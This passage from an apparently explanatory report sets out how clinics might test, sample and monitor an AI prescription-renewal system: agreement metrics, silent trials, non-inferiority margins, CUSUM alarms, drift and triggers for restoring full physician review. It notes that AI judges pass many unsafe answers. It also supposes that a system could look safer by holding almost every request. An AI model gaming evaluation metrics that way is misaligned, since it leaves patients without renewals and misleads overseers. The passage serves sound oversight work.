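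The result also depends on how agreement is defined. *AI Doctor Achieves 99% Treatment Plan Consistency with Clinicians* (2025), published by Doctronic, the company whose renewal system Utah is testing, reports on 500 urgent-care patients. The AI's first diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases, one of its first four did in 95.4%, and its treatment plan was consistent with the clinician's in 99.2%. If a gate required 95% agreement, the system would fail on the first measure and pass on the other two. The company also reports no clinical hallucinations, but with 500 cases the true rate could still be as high as 0.6%. Because the patients came for urgent care, the study is weak evidence about renewals.

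Finally, an agreement rate gives every disagreement the same weight. Suppose two systems each disagree with physicians in five of 100 cases. One system's disagreements are all about whether to supply 60 or 90 days of tablets, while the other's include an approval for a drug to which the patient is severely allergic. Weighting errors by harm separates the two systems, but a single rare error can then dominate the total and make it vary widely from month to month. A separate limit for each level of severity is probably better, for example minor errors in at most 3% of cases and no serious errors in 3,000 cases.

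### Second opinions on disagreements only

When a physician disagrees with the system, it seems fair to ask a second physician who was right. Suppose physicians agree with 950 of 1,000 outputs, and a second physician sides with the system in 30 of the 50 disagreements. If the clinics count those 30 as agreements, the agreement rate rises from 95% to 98%.

This practice is called discrepant resolution, and it can only raise the agreement rate or leave it unchanged. A second opinion can turn a disagreement into an agreement, but nobody rechecks the 950 agreements for errors that both the system and the first physician missed. Even tossing a coin for each disagreement would raise the rate to about 97.5%. In the FDA's 220-person example, discrepant resolution raises apparent agreement from 95.9% to 99.5%, although the new test is right in only 96.4% of cases.

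*Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a systematic review, reports that experts typically advise against the method because its estimates are biased. Researchers still use it. *Multicenter evaluation of the multiplex polymerase chain reaction QIAstat-Dx Meningitis/Encephalitis Panel*, a study of a laboratory test for brain infections, investigated 62 discrepant results and reported that agreement on positives "improved to 95.3%". *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel* also investigated discrepant results, but reported the findings separately and did not change the original performance figures.

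To estimate how often the system is right, the clinics also need to check a random sample of the agreements. Suppose an independent panel examines all 50 disagreements and finds the system wrong in 20. It also examines 200 of the 950 agreements and finds the system wrong in two. Scaled up to all 950 agreements, that is about 9.5 errors, which brings the total to 29.5, or about 3% of the 1,000 cases. Discrepant resolution would have put the figure at 2%. The 3% estimate is still rough, because two errors in 200 are compatible with anything from 3 to 34 errors in the full 950.

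### Silent trials and blinded review

In a silent trial, the physician decides without seeing the AI's output, so automation bias cannot inflate agreement. McCradden, London and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in context*, see a major gap in local evidence on the performance, safety and fairness of AI tools. Silent trials can help fill that gap, but only if someone establishes the right answers. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* screened 891 articles and found 75 that described silent trials. Nearly all reported technical performance measures, but far fewer checked the outputs against what was clinically true of the patients.

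The correct answer can be hard to establish. *The silent trial*, which tested a model that reads kidney ultrasounds, counted a kidney as obstructed if the patient later had surgery. The paper acknowledges that the decision to operate can vary with the patient's preferences and the surgeon's judgement. A renewal trial that used the physician's decision as the correct answer would have the same problem, and would mark the AI wrong whenever it avoided a physician's mistake.

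A silent trial can also reveal practical problems that an agreement rate does not measure. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* recommends fixing the version of the model before the trial, then measuring how often data are missing and how often the model cannot support a patient. Those figures would show how many renewals the system could handle at all.

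*Transforming sepsis management* raises the ethical difficulty that a silent system may make a prediction that could have helped a patient, but no clinician sees it. For renewals, the clinics could reduce the problem by comparing the system's decision with the physician's as soon as she has recorded hers. If the system had held a renewal because of an allergy that she overlooked, someone could call her before the patient collected the drug. Her original decision would still be on record for the trial.

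Blinded review removes another source of bias, the reviewer's opinion of AI. Reviewers receive decisions by physicians and by the system in the same format, without knowing which is which. In *Bridging the Post-discharge Gap* (2026), 16 physicians from six specialties rated answers to 85 cases this way and scored every version of the AI above the answers written by physicians. Half of the score was for completeness, which favours a system that doesn't work under time pressure. The physicians also ranked the answers differently from the language models that had judged them, so a hospital shouldn't assume that an AI judge can replace clinicians in a calibration period.

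The clinics can compare the system's rate of agreement with physicians to the rate at which physicians agree with each other. Suppose two physicians independently decide the same 300 requests and agree on 276 of them, or 92%. A gate that required the system to agree with a physician 95% of the time would then set a higher standard than the physicians themselves meet. If the system, also working independently, agrees with each of them about 92% of the time, it matches a physician's decisions about as often as another physician does. It could still be less safe, because the physicians might disagree mainly about the number of tablets while the system disagrees with them about allergies.

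The most direct evidence is what happens to patients afterwards, such as side effects, missed doses and hospital admissions, but it is scarce. HealthDay's *Huge Gap Exists Between Regulatory Authorization, Clinical Validation of AI Medical Devices* (2026) reports that researchers found evaluations of clinical effectiveness for only three of 1,357 FDA-authorised AI devices. This may be partly because such evaluations need so many cases. If one renewal in 100 is wrong and one wrong renewal in 100 leads to an admission, the clinics would see one such admission in 10,000 renewals. They could not compare the system with physicians on admissions within any reasonable calibration period, but they could look for earlier signs of trouble, such as calls from pharmacists.

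### A staged trial in Boston

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) combined several of these methods. The study tested AMIE, a Google system related to g-AMIE, at a primary care practice in Boston between April and November 2025. Before an urgent-care appointment, patients described their problem to AMIE by text, and AMIE suggested possible diagnoses to discuss with their clinician.

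A physician watched every conversation live and had to interrupt if the patient seemed at immediate risk of harming themselves or others, was significantly distressed by AMIE, faced potential clinical harm, or asked to stop. The researchers paused after ten patients to check that this supervision worked. They had decided in advance to end recruitment at 100 completed conversations or 200 consenting patients, whichever came first.

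No supervisor had to stop any of the 100 conversations, but the true rate of conversations that need stopping could still be as high as 3%. The researchers also switched to a faster model after 50 conversations because of delays. If the two models count as different systems, each was tested in only 50 conversations, and the upper limit for each is 5.8%. Supervisors made remarks to patients three times, once to correct AMIE about the date of an operation.

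Eight weeks after each appointment, a panel that had not seen AMIE's output worked out the final diagnosis from the patient's record. AMIE had listed that diagnosis in 88 of 98 cases and put it first in 55. The panel's diagnoses were not fully independent of AMIE, though. In 52 cases no test confirmed the diagnosis, so the panel had to rely on a clinician's judgement, and the treating clinician had received AMIE's list before the appointment. AMIE did somewhat better in those cases than in the 46 where a test confirmed the diagnosis.

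Three physicians also rated AMIE's diagnoses and plans against those of the treating clinicians, without being told which were which. The researchers cut the lists of diagnoses to equal length and put the plans into a common format, and the raters identified the source correctly in 59% of cases. The ratings showed no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or the safety and appropriateness of the plans, but the physicians rated the clinicians' plans as more practical and cost-effective. These results support a larger supervised trial but not removing the supervisor, because 100 conversations are too few to exclude a rare but serious failure.

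### Non-inferiority

Failing to find a difference is weak evidence that two things are equally good, since a small study may miss a large difference. A non-inferiority test checks whether the data exclude a difference larger than a margin the organisation set before seeing any results.

Suppose the clinics will accept a system whose error rate is up to one percentage point higher than the physicians' rate. Physicians make 20 errors in 1,000 renewals, and the system makes 20 in another 1,000. The observed difference is zero, but its 95% interval runs from −1.2 to +1.2 points. The system might be worse by more than one point, so it has not passed. If each makes 40 errors in 2,000 renewals, the interval shrinks to about 0.9 points either way, and the system passes.

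Passing means little if the margin is too wide. When an error does 500 units of harm, as in the levothyroxine example, one more error in 100 renewals adds an average of 5 units of harm per renewal, while skipping the review saves only 1 unit. The clinics should therefore base the margin on the harm an error does. For dangerous drugs, that margin will often be too small to test with the cases they have.

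The form of the answers can also affect the result. *Phase-Based Dynamic Prediction of Delayed Cerebral Ischemia After Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage* compared how well a version of ChatGPT and two intensive care specialists predicted a loss of blood flow to the brain after a burst aneurysm. ChatGPT met the planned test of non-inferiority in all three phases of care. But it gave its predictions as probabilities, while the specialists chose among four categories. When the researchers converted its probabilities to the same four categories, they could no longer show non-inferiority in the first phase.

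ChatGPT also gave false reassurance less often than the specialists, which the paper attributes to its more cautious classification of risk. A renewal system could achieve the same result by holding almost every request. The clinics should therefore limit wrong holds as well as wrong approvals.

### Rare drugs and under-represented patients

A system can have a low overall error rate and still work badly for one group of patients. If it makes five errors in 950 routine renewals and five in 50 renewals for patients with kidney disease, its overall error rate is 1%, but its error rate for the patients with kidney disease is 10%.

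A calibration period also reveals least about small groups. If the 1,000 renewals include 20 for an antiarrhythmic and physicians find no errors among them, the true error rate for that drug could still be as high as 14%. Reviewing another 1,000 renewals of the same mix, and again finding no antiarrhythmic errors, would lower that limit only to about 7%. The clinics would learn more by collecting antiarrhythmic renewals specifically, or they could keep reviewing every antiarrhythmic renewal and apply the gate only to common drugs.

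Some patients never enter the data. The FDA warns that leaving out difficult cases makes a test look better than it will be in use, and that adding more patients like those already included does not correct this. In the Boston trial, Brodeur and colleagues excluded patients who were pregnant, had a mental health complaint or could use AMIE only on a mobile phone. More than half of the clinic's urgent-care visits were by people over 60, but only 39% of participants were known to be 50 or older. A hospital could not use this trial to justify less supervision for the patients the trial left out.

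Testing more groups separately makes it more likely that at least one will pass by luck. If the system's error rate is exactly at the limit in each of 20 groups, and each test has a 5% chance of passing such a system, on average one group will pass. The clinics should name the groups in advance and keep the list short, choosing those in which errors are likely or would do the most harm.

### Repeated looks and favourable moments

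Suppose the gate requires 250 consecutive renewals without a serious error, and the count restarts after each error. A system that makes a serious error in 2% of renewals has only a 0.6% chance of passing on the first 250. But if the clinics keep counting, it is certain to pass eventually. On average this takes about 7,800 renewals, or eight months at 1,000 a month.

The same thing happens with percentages. If the agreement rate stays around 94.5% and a manager checks it every Friday, it will probably reach 95% on some Friday, and she can end the calibration period that day. She may do this without intending to cheat, because people naturally keep collecting data after a disappointing result and stop after a good one.

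The simplest protection is to fix the number of cases and test once. If the clinics want to look earlier, they can plan five looks and allow a 1% chance of a false pass at each, which keeps the total chance at or below 5%. The 3 in the shortcut then becomes 4.6, so excluding a rate of 1 in 1,000 takes about 4,600 clean cases. The clinics can still stop early for harm, because extra looks are a problem only when they offer another chance to pass.

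Leaving out awkward cases has a similar effect. In Boston, 114 patients started a conversation and 100 completed it. Five of the other 14 dropped out because the system failed. Clinics that omit such failures will overestimate how dependable the system is. Selection also affects which studies are published. Maru and colleagues (2025) found that more than 80% of AI studies completed between 2010 and 2023 had not disclosed their findings three years later. If good results are more likely to be published, a hospital that relies on published calibration periods will see unusually favourable results.

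### Do physicians face such a test?

Physicians also start under supervision. In the Boston clinic, resident physicians had to settle their final plans under a senior colleague's oversight. Credentialing Resource Center's *Tip of the week* describes how hospitals also track individual physicians' performance on measures such as giving aspirin to heart attack patients. These checks are much looser than the tests in this section, and few physicians could say what their error rate on renewals is. Supporters of AI may also point out that nobody asks a new physician for 3,000 renewals without a serious error before she works alone.

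There are reasons to ask for more from an AI system than from a physician. A physician who misreads old labels affects her own patients, while a system with the same fault repeats it in every clinic that uses it. Her training and examinations are also reasonable evidence that she will cope with an unfamiliar situation, whereas a good record on routine renewals is much weaker evidence that an AI system will.

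The objection is valid against a gate that demands near perfection. If physicians make a serious error in 1% of renewals, refusing to use a system that makes one in 0.3% would harm patients. The clinics should measure physicians' error rate on the same cases, which they can do in a silent trial. However, review may be needed even if the system beats unaided physicians. If reviewers would catch 60% of its remaining errors with little effort, patients are still better off with review. The comparison with physicians helps the clinics decide whether to use the system, but they should decide whether to stop reviewing it based on the errors that review prevents.

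### What a written gate should contain

The clinics should write the gate before the calibration period starts and give each of these items a specific value:

- The scope, meaning the drugs, patients and software version that the decision will cover, and the form of review that will follow. A later change to the software may require a new test.
- The claim to be tested, for example that fewer than 1 levothyroxine renewal in 300 contains an error, with 95% confidence.
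- Definitions of an error and of each level of severity, with a separate limit for each level and for safe requests that the system wrongly holds.
- The method for establishing the right answer, including who decides, what they can see, and how many agreements they will check at random.
- The lowest acceptable detection rate for reviewers, and how the clinics will measure it.
- The comparison with physicians, and the non-inferiority margin if there is one, with the reasoning about harm behind it.
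- The number of cases required, in total and in each named group, and what happens to groups that fall short.
- The dates or case counts at which anyone may test the results, and the standard for passing at each.
- Rules for counting missing data, system failures and cases that the system escalates.
- Events that stop the period at once, such as a death or a serious injury that the system may have caused.
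- The consequences of a pass, a failure and an inconclusive result. Full review should continue after an inconclusive result, since too few cases are no evidence of safety.
- The person who makes the decision, and any financial interest she has in the outcome.

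## Sampling after full review ends, and when to bring it back

When a system passes its gate, the clinics know how often it erred during the calibration period. Its error rate may be different a year later, when the patients, the records and perhaps the software have changed. After full review ends, physicians therefore keep checking a sample of the outputs that reached patients without review. The clinics use the sample to estimate the error rate among those outputs and to notice when it rises.

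Suppose the renewal service has grown and now releases 1,000 approvals a month that no physician reads first. Physicians check 100 of them soon after release. At three minutes each, this takes five hours a month instead of 50.

### Why escalated cases are not a sample

Physicians who read only escalated cases miss the system's confident errors and can't tell when those errors become more common. Suppose they find eight errors a month in their queue, and the released approvals contain another five that nobody sees. Then a manufacturer redesigns its labels, and the system starts to misread the strength on 20 approvals a month with high confidence. The released approvals now contain 25 errors a month, but physicians still find eight in their queue, so the clinics' monthly figures don't change.

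An AI judge, a second model that grades outputs and flags suspicious ones, helps only with errors it can recognise. In *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI*, Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues (2026) cite a study in which eight designs of judge could barely tell a complete clinical note from the same note with a fact removed. In another study they cite, judges passed 89% to 100% of the answers physicians had rated unsafe. Abou Mrad and colleagues therefore want clinicians to review a random sample of the cases the judge did not flag, without seeing its verdict.

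### Three ways to draw the sample

In a simple random sample, every approval has the same chance of selection, here 10%. If physicians find two errors among the 100 sampled approvals, the estimated error rate is 2%. But the sample will include few cases from small groups. If 100 of the 1,000 approvals are for patients with kidney disease, the sample will contain about ten of them, and in some months only five or six.

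A stratified sample takes a fixed number from each group, such as ten patients with kidney disease and 90 others. A risk-weighted sample takes a larger share of the groups in which errors are more likely or more harmful. For example, CAP Today reports that under the College of American Pathologists' checklist, laboratories that recheck negative cervical smears are to include those that followed a positive test for HPV, the virus that causes most cervical cancer.

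Unequal shares distort the raw error rate, so analysts have to weight the results. Each reviewed case counts as 1 divided by its chance of selection:

estimated errors = Σ (1/π_i), added up over the wrong outputs in the sample

where π_i is the chance that output i had of entering the sample. Suppose physicians review 50 of the 100 kidney patients and 50 of the 900 others. They find four errors in the first group and one in the second. The raw rate is 5 in 100, or 5%. But each kidney patient had a 1 in 2 chance of selection and counts as 2, while each of the others had a 1 in 18 chance and counts as 18. The estimate is 4 × 2 + 1 × 18 = 26 errors in 1,000, or 2.6%.

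*Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* used the same weights for the 150 AI errors that its annotators rated. Within each group, the researchers sorted the errors by case and selected them at regular intervals from a random starting point, so the sample rarely contained two errors from one hospital admission. Clinics could sort approvals by patient for the same reason.

The next table compares the designs, assuming the released approvals contain 26 errors, 8 among kidney patients and 18 among the others. The last column gives the standard error, the typical distance between the estimate and the true total.

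| Design | Kidney patients reviewed | Others reviewed | Errors in the sample, on average | Standard error of the estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random | About 10 | About 90 | 2.6 | 15 |
| Stratified, equal shares | 10 | 90 | 2.6 | 15 |
| Risk-weighted | 50 | 50 | 5.0 | 18 |

The risk-weighted sample contains almost twice as many errors, and the chance that it misses all eight errors among kidney patients falls from 42% to 0.3%. But its estimate of the overall error rate is slightly worse, because every error among the other patients counts 18 times. Clinics that want to track the overall rate and protect a vulnerable group could review a random 10% of all outputs and add more cases from that group. Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend reporting the two parts separately.

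### What a 10% sample can detect

The chance that 100 reviewed approvals contain no error is 13% (0.98^100) if each approval has a 2% chance of being wrong, and about 90% (0.999^100) if each has a 1 in 1,000 chance.

| True error rate | Wrong approvals per month | Chance that one month's sample contains none | Chance that a year's samples contain none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 20 | 13% | Under 0.1% |
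| 0.5% | 5 | 61% | 0.2% |
| 0.1% | 1 | 90% | 30% |
| 0.01% | 0.1 | 99% | 89% |

These figures assume that physicians notice every error in the sample. If they notice 60%, they will find no errors in 30% of months when the true error rate is 2%. A month with no errors found is therefore weak evidence that the rate is low, and by the zero-error shortcut from the calibration period, it rules out only rates above 3%. A single error is also weak evidence of a problem, since at an error rate of 0.5% about 39% of monthly samples contain at least one.

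A more useful measure may be how many patients an error reaches before a physician finds the first case. A wrong approval has a 10% chance of entering the sample, and a physician who reads it has a 60% chance of noticing the error, so the clinics find 6% of wrong approvals. On average, about 17 will occur before they find one. This average is the same for common and rare errors, but rare errors take longer to reach it. Raising the sample to 20% would halve the average to about eight and take another five hours a month.

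The clinics can probably accept 17 cases of an approval supplying 90 days of tablets instead of 60 before anyone notices, but they can't accept 17 approvals of a drug to which the patient is severely allergic. Sampling works for errors that are fairly common and do moderate harm, and the clinics need another method for the rest.

Incident reports can come from any of the 1,000 approvals, so they may reveal a rare error long before the sample does. A pharmacist may question a dose, or an emergency department may see a patient with a reaction. But a month without reports may only mean that nobody noticed an error, or that the people who noticed did not know an AI was involved. Pharmacists and patients need an easy way to report, and the clinics must be able to trace each report to the original approval.

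Outcome data can reveal errors that nobody recognised at the time. *Reasons for truly negative cytology reports* (Macios, Komerska and Nowakowski, 2023) describes how Poland's cervical screening programme linked its records to the national cancer registry to find women who had developed cancer within 42 months of a negative smear. The researchers mixed each of these smears with two others, and three experienced pathologists independently reassessed them all. The clinics could similarly link approvals to blood tests, hospital admissions and dose changes over the next 90 days. However, the patient has usually come to harm by the time the data arrive.

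If even one case would be too many, as with the antiarrhythmic in the earlier example, the clinics should keep reviewing every output before release.

### The 10% rule for cervical smears

Laboratories that read cervical smears have combined escalation with sampling for decades, although the work they check is mostly human. A cytotechnologist, a technician trained to examine cells, reads the smears first. US federal regulations (eCFR) require a more senior specialist to confirm every smear that looks abnormal. A second qualified person must also recheck at least 10% of the cases that cytotechnologists read as negative before the laboratory reports the results. The laboratory must choose these cases at random from its whole caseload and include patients with a higher than average chance of cervical cancer.

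The rule also requires a laboratory that finds a high-grade abnormality or cancer to review the patient's negative specimens from the previous five years, if it still has them. If the laboratory discovers a mistake that affects her current care, it must tell her physician and issue an amended report.

*Regulatory Closure of Cervical Cytology Laboratories* (1997), guidance from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), explains why the random part matters. A review that concentrates on high-risk patients can reveal problems with particular staff or practices, but only a random review can give the false-negative rate, the share of abnormal smears that the laboratory missed. In CDC's example, a laboratory finds 20 abnormal smears among 1,000. A second reading of the other 980 finds five more, so the false-negative rate is 5 in 25, or 20%. A laboratory that rechecked 10% of the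 980 would have a 59% chance of finding none of the five.

The choice of cases strongly affects how many mistakes reviewers find. CDC's *Appendix A. False Negatives and False Negative Rates (FNRs)* lists three reviews of negative smears from one state laboratory. Reviewers found missed abnormalities in 0.7% of a random sample, 1.5% of smears from a high-risk population, and 13.6% of smears from the five years before a patient's high-grade abnormality or cancer. Looking back from a known bad outcome is therefore a very efficient way to find mistakes, but the 13.6% figure does not mean that the laboratory missed 13.6% of abnormalities.

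A Brazilian thesis, *Eficiência do pré-escrutínio rápido, revisão aleatória de 10% e critérios clínicos* (Tavares, 2007), compared the 10% review with two alternatives in a study of 6,135 smears. The random 10% review found seven abnormal smears that routine reading had missed, none of them high-grade. A review of patients with clinical risk factors found 32. Rapid prescreening, in which a cytologist looks briefly at every smear before the full reading, found 132.

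If the seven came from a tenth of the smears, the estimated total is about 70 missed abnormalities. The random review had a sensitivity of only 53.8%, and correcting for that raises the estimate to 130, close to the 132 that prescreening found. The match is partly due to the study design, which could count only abnormalities that at least one of the methods had caught. Still, a small random sample gave a reasonable estimate of how many abnormalities had been missed, although it corrected almost none of them.

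Few laboratories can make this correction, because they don't know how many errors their second readers miss. *Surrogate indicators of sensitivity in gynecologic cytology* (Renshaw, Brimo and Auger, 2009) cites a trial in which rescreening caught only 30% of missed smears with atypical cells, the mildest abnormality, and none of the more serious ones. Most US laboratories that rely on rescreening report a sensitivity well above 95%, while large blinded studies put it around 80%. Suppose a laboratory finds 95 abnormal smears and its recheck suggests it missed five, for an apparent sensitivity of 95%. If the recheck catches only 30% of missed smears, the laboratory missed about 17, and its sensitivity is 85%.

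Rapid prescreening avoids this problem because the cytologist sees abnormal and normal smears together, and the laboratory can count how many abnormal ones she catches. Renshaw and colleagues used this method to estimate sensitivity at McGill University's hospitals in Montreal, where prescreeners spent 45 to 90 seconds on each of 51,792 smears. Sensitivity was 85% to 88% for the laboratory but ranged from 64% to 100% for individual staff. Wales chose a 60-second recheck of all smears read as negative or inadequate over a full-speed recheck of 10%. At least two laboratories added known abnormal smears to test the rechecking, according to *Technological advances*, a review of the Welsh programme.

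For prescription renewals, a brief look at every approval may correct more errors than a thorough check of one in ten. The clinics still need the thorough sample to find mistakes that the brief look misses. They also need planted errors or a second reader to measure how well the sample works.

### Rules for inspecting more or less

The smear rule sets a minimum of 10% whatever the reviewers find. Factories instead adjust how strictly they inspect according to recent results. In acceptance sampling, an inspector checks a sample from each batch of goods and accepts the batch if the sample has few enough defects. ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026), the latest edition of the international standard ISO 2859-1, provides for normal, tightened and reduced inspection. Switching to tightened inspection protects the buyer when quality falls, and reduced inspection rewards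 a supplier whose quality stays good. The new edition also lets inspectors skip some batches when a supplier has a good record.

SQC Online's *Switching Rules (ISO 2859-1)* summarises the main steps, without stating which edition they come from:

| Current inspection | What happens | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 2 of 5 or fewer consecutive batches fail | Tightened |
| Tightened | 5 consecutive batches pass | Normal |
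| Tightened | 5 batches fail | Stop accepting on the basis of samples |
| Normal | A score based on recent results reaches 30 | Reduced |
| Reduced | 1 batch fails | Normal |

One failure ends reduced inspection, and restoring it takes a run of good batches. The same approach would suit clinics, because a month of too little review can injure patients, while a month of unnecessary review takes some physician time.

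The rules apply to more than manufactured goods, and the previous edition covered data, records and administrative procedures (ISO, 1999). But a factory can hold back a failed batch, whereas the renewals in a failed monthly sample have already gone to patients. Monthly batches also make the response slow. Suppose a month fails if its sample of 100 contains two or more errors. If the error rate rises from 0.5% to 2%, tightened inspection would start after 3.4 months on average, and stopping would take at least five more months.

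### A cumulative-sum chart

A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart usually responds sooner because it adds up evidence case by case instead of waiting for the end of a batch. Surgeons already use such charts. The clinics choose an acceptable error rate, here 0.5%, and a rate they want to detect, here 2%. After each reviewed case, they add a number that reflects how much better the higher rate explains the result than the lower one:

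- for an error, ln(0.02/0.005) = +1.39;
- for a correct output, ln(0.98/0.995) = −0.015.

If the total would fall below zero, they set it to zero. Otherwise a long good period could push the total far below zero, and the system could then make many new errors before the chart gave a warning.

Suppose the total is zero and the 40th case contains an error, which raises the total to 1.39. The next 19 cases are correct and bring it down to 1.10. An error in the 60th case raises it to 2.48, another 19 correct cases lower it to 2.20, and an error in the 80th case raises it to 3.58. If the clinics have set the limit at 3.5, this triggers an alarm. After a single error, about 91 correct cases would have brought the total back to zero.

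The limit determines the balance between delay and false alarms. With a limit of 3.5 and a steady error rate of 0.5%, the chart gives a false alarm about once in 5,600 reviewed cases, or about every four and a half years at 100 cases a month. If the rate rises to 2%, the alarm comes after about 230 cases on average, or 2.3 months. That is a month sooner than with the batch rule, with slightly fewer false alarms. Even so, about 47 wrong approvals would reach patients in that time, compared with 12 at the old rate.

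The delay is longer if physicians miss errors. If they catch 60% of errors, they record a true error rate of 2% as 1.2%, and the average delay rises to about 600 cases, or six months. The clinics can cut this to about 390 cases by basing the chart on the rates physicians would record, 0.3% and 1.2%.

A risk-adjusted chart accounts for how difficult each case is, so a month with many kidney patients doesn't set off an alarm by itself. Abou Mrad and colleagues suggest using these charts to track how often clinicians disagree with an AI judge. They also suggest a related method that researchers applied retrospectively to deaths among children who had heart surgery in Bristol and among patients of Harold Shipman, an English GP who murdered many of them. These are proposals, and Abou Mrad and colleagues say that their evidence requirements still need testing.

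### Drift

Drift is a change over time in patients, data or practice that alters how often the system makes errors. Hospitals seem poorly prepared to detect it. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review which found that only 9% of FDA-registered AI healthcare tools included a plan for surveillance after deployment, and describes existing monitoring as often manual, sporadic and reactive.

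They propose testing separately whether the data have changed and whether performance has declined, because either can happen without the other. For example, the clinics might take on many younger patients, whose renewals are just as easy for the system. Or a new guideline might require a blood test that the system does not look for, so approvals become wrong even though the requests look the same.

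Testing for a change in the data takes little work, because the software can count every request and no physician has to establish the right answer. In the original example, the system held 13.5% of requests. If it holds only 9% of more than 1,000 requests one month, the drop is very unlikely to be due to chance. It may mean that patients are healthier, or that the system has stopped detecting overdue tests.

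Indirect signs like this are most useful when performance is already poor. Renshaw and colleagues tested whether the share of smears that a cytotechnologist called abnormal could be used to estimate her sensitivity. When the laboratory's overall sensitivity was 85%, the correlation was 0.83 (1 is a perfect match). At 88% it was only 0.28, and in a group of staff with a sensitivity of 95% it disappeared. The comparisons covered only 11 to 15 people, but they suggest that a steady hold rate is weak evidence that a good system isn't getting slightly worse.

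If errors rise, the clinics need to know whether the system or its patients have changed. Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend repeatedly testing an AI judge on a fixed set of cases that clinicians have already labelled, and the clinics can do the same with the renewal system. If its answers to these cases change, the software has changed. If they stay the same while errors rise on new cases, the cause is more likely to be the patients, the records or stricter reviewers. The clinics still need to check new cases, because the fixed set contains no new drugs, labels or guidelines.

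### How much evidence survives an update

A system can change without the clinics deciding to change it. Abou Mrad and colleagues point out that when a vendor updates the underlying model, it creates a new version even if the product's name stays the same. Small changes can have large effects. In an audit of three commercial AI scribes, which write up consultations, changing only the instruction given to an AI judge raised the share of suspected errors it confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%.

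The strictest policy would be to discard all earlier evidence and repeat the calibration period. ISO's standard has a similar rule for factories, where it applies separately to each production process. But if the gate requires 3,000 cases and the vendor updates the model every month, the clinics would never finish a test before the next version arrived.

They can keep some of the evidence from the old version by running the new version on old requests. Suppose they have kept 3,000 requests from the calibration period, in which physicians found no serious error. If the new version makes the same decision on 2,940 of them, physicians have already checked those decisions and need to review only the 60 that changed, which takes three hours instead of 150. If they find no serious error in the 60, the new version has also made no serious error that physicians could find in the 3,000 requests.

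This method has three limits:

- A new version may ask patients different questions, and nobody knows how last year's patients would have answered them. The clinics can replay a photograph of a label but not a conversation.
- The old cases may no longer resemble the current ones.
- If the developer sees the results and adjusts the system until it passes, the test is no longer independent. Abou Mrad and colleagues want developers to use cases that had no part in building or choosing the new version.

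Updates that could cause more harm should get more testing. Abou Mrad and colleagues would accept a blinded comparison on stored cases, followed by a monitored release, for a narrow, low-risk change. If a change is broad, high-risk and hard to reverse, they want a trial in the setting where clinicians will use the system. A new layout for the approval message might need only the comparison on stored cases, while a new model that interviews patients should go back to full review until it passes a gate. Regulators can approve some changes in advance, but the clinics would still need local evidence. The clinics should also ask the vendor to notify them of every update and to let them return to the previous version.

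### What should bring full review back

The clinics should agree on the triggers for returning to full review before they reduce it, because a manager who has already reassigned the reviewers will have reasons to explain away a warning.

| Trigger | Example | First response |
|---|---|---|
| Serious event | A patient goes to hospital after a renewal of a drug she is allergic to | Full pre-release review that day, for all drugs until the cause is clear |
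| Crossed limit | The cumulative sum passes 3.5 | Full review of the next 250 approvals |
| Drift | The share of requests held falls from 13.5% to 9% | Full review of the affected group until someone explains the change |
| New population | The clinics take over a practice with many patients over 80 | Full review of those patients until the system passes a gate for them |
| New model version | The vendor replaces the underlying model | Replay of old cases, then full review if the change is broad or risky |

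A return to full review can be brief if the alarm was false. Reading the next 250 approvals takes about a week and 12.5 hours of physician time. They would contain four or more errors only 4% of the time at an error rate of 0.5%, but 74% of the time at 2%. Finding four or more is therefore a good reason to continue full review until the system passes a new gate. Finding fewer is only mildly reassuring, because it would happen about a quarter of the time even at a 2% error rate.

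Qiu and colleagues, whose gate for AI diagnoses relied on simulated patients, similarly want hospitals to monitor errors in the diagnoses that clinicians do not review after launch. If problems appear, they want hospitals to recalibrate the system or send every case back to clinicians. They also warn against transferring a threshold directly from one hospital to another, which supports bringing back full review when the system is used with a new patient population.

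Returning to full review protects only future patients, so the clinics also have to deal with approvals already issued. Under US laboratory regulations, if a routine control test fails, the laboratory must evaluate all patient results since the last acceptable run to see whether the fault affected them. After an alarm, the clinics could likewise recheck all approvals issued since the last period for which they have good evidence that the system was working. One clean sample of 100 would not be enough evidence.

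However, rechecking everything may be a poor use of time. CDC describes a Rhode Island hospital that rechecked almost 30,000 smears after inspectors found serious deficiencies in 1993. The laboratory had been right in 99.4% of cases. CDC's working group preferred to ask women to have a new smear, which would also show their current condition. If the clinics know that the system misread one manufacturer's labels, they can search for those approvals. If they don't know the cause, a message asking patients to check their tablets against their latest prescription might protect them sooner than having a physician work through months of records, provided someone follows up with patients who don't reply.

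### Whether enough reviewers remain

All these responses depend on having physicians available. Moving from a 10% sample to full review raises the work from five hours a month to 50. If each physician can spare ten hours a month, the clinics need five who know the system, but the sample may have given only one of them regular practice at reviewing. The others may also have lost some of their skill at working without AI. *The status of cervical cytology in Swaziland, Southern Africa* reports that severe staff shortages sometimes prevented a laboratory from completing even a 10% recheck or a rapid review.

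Asking one physician to read all 1,000 approvals would not solve the problem, because hurried reviewers miss more errors. The smear regulations limit each person to 100 slides in 24 hours, and require laboratories to set a personal limit for each screener and reassess it at least every six months. The clinics could set similar limits and decide beforehand what happens to requests that exceed them. If they can review only 300 approvals a month, the system should approve no more than 300. It should first stop approving the drugs that could do the most harm, and patients whose requests it no longer handles should go back to ordinary appointments or renewal requests.

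Abou Mrad and colleagues advise checking before release that a fallback works. For the renewal service, this could mean one week of full review every three months, rotated among the physicians who would have to do it in an emergency. Each week would take about 12.5 hours, show how long the queue becomes, and add 250 reviewed cases to the evidence about the system's error rate.

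## Imaging systems that replaced some human readings

The renewal clinics are hypothetical, but laboratories and hospitals have used machines to replace some human readings of medical images since the 1990s. With four of the five systems in the table, no human read some patients' images. In the Swedish mammography trial, which tested the fifth, a radiologist still read every scan.

| System | Images | Human reading removed | Where a missed case would show up |
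|---|---|---|---|
| AutoPap, later FocalPoint | Cervical smears | The only routine reading, for up to 25% of smears | A later smear or a cancer diagnosis |
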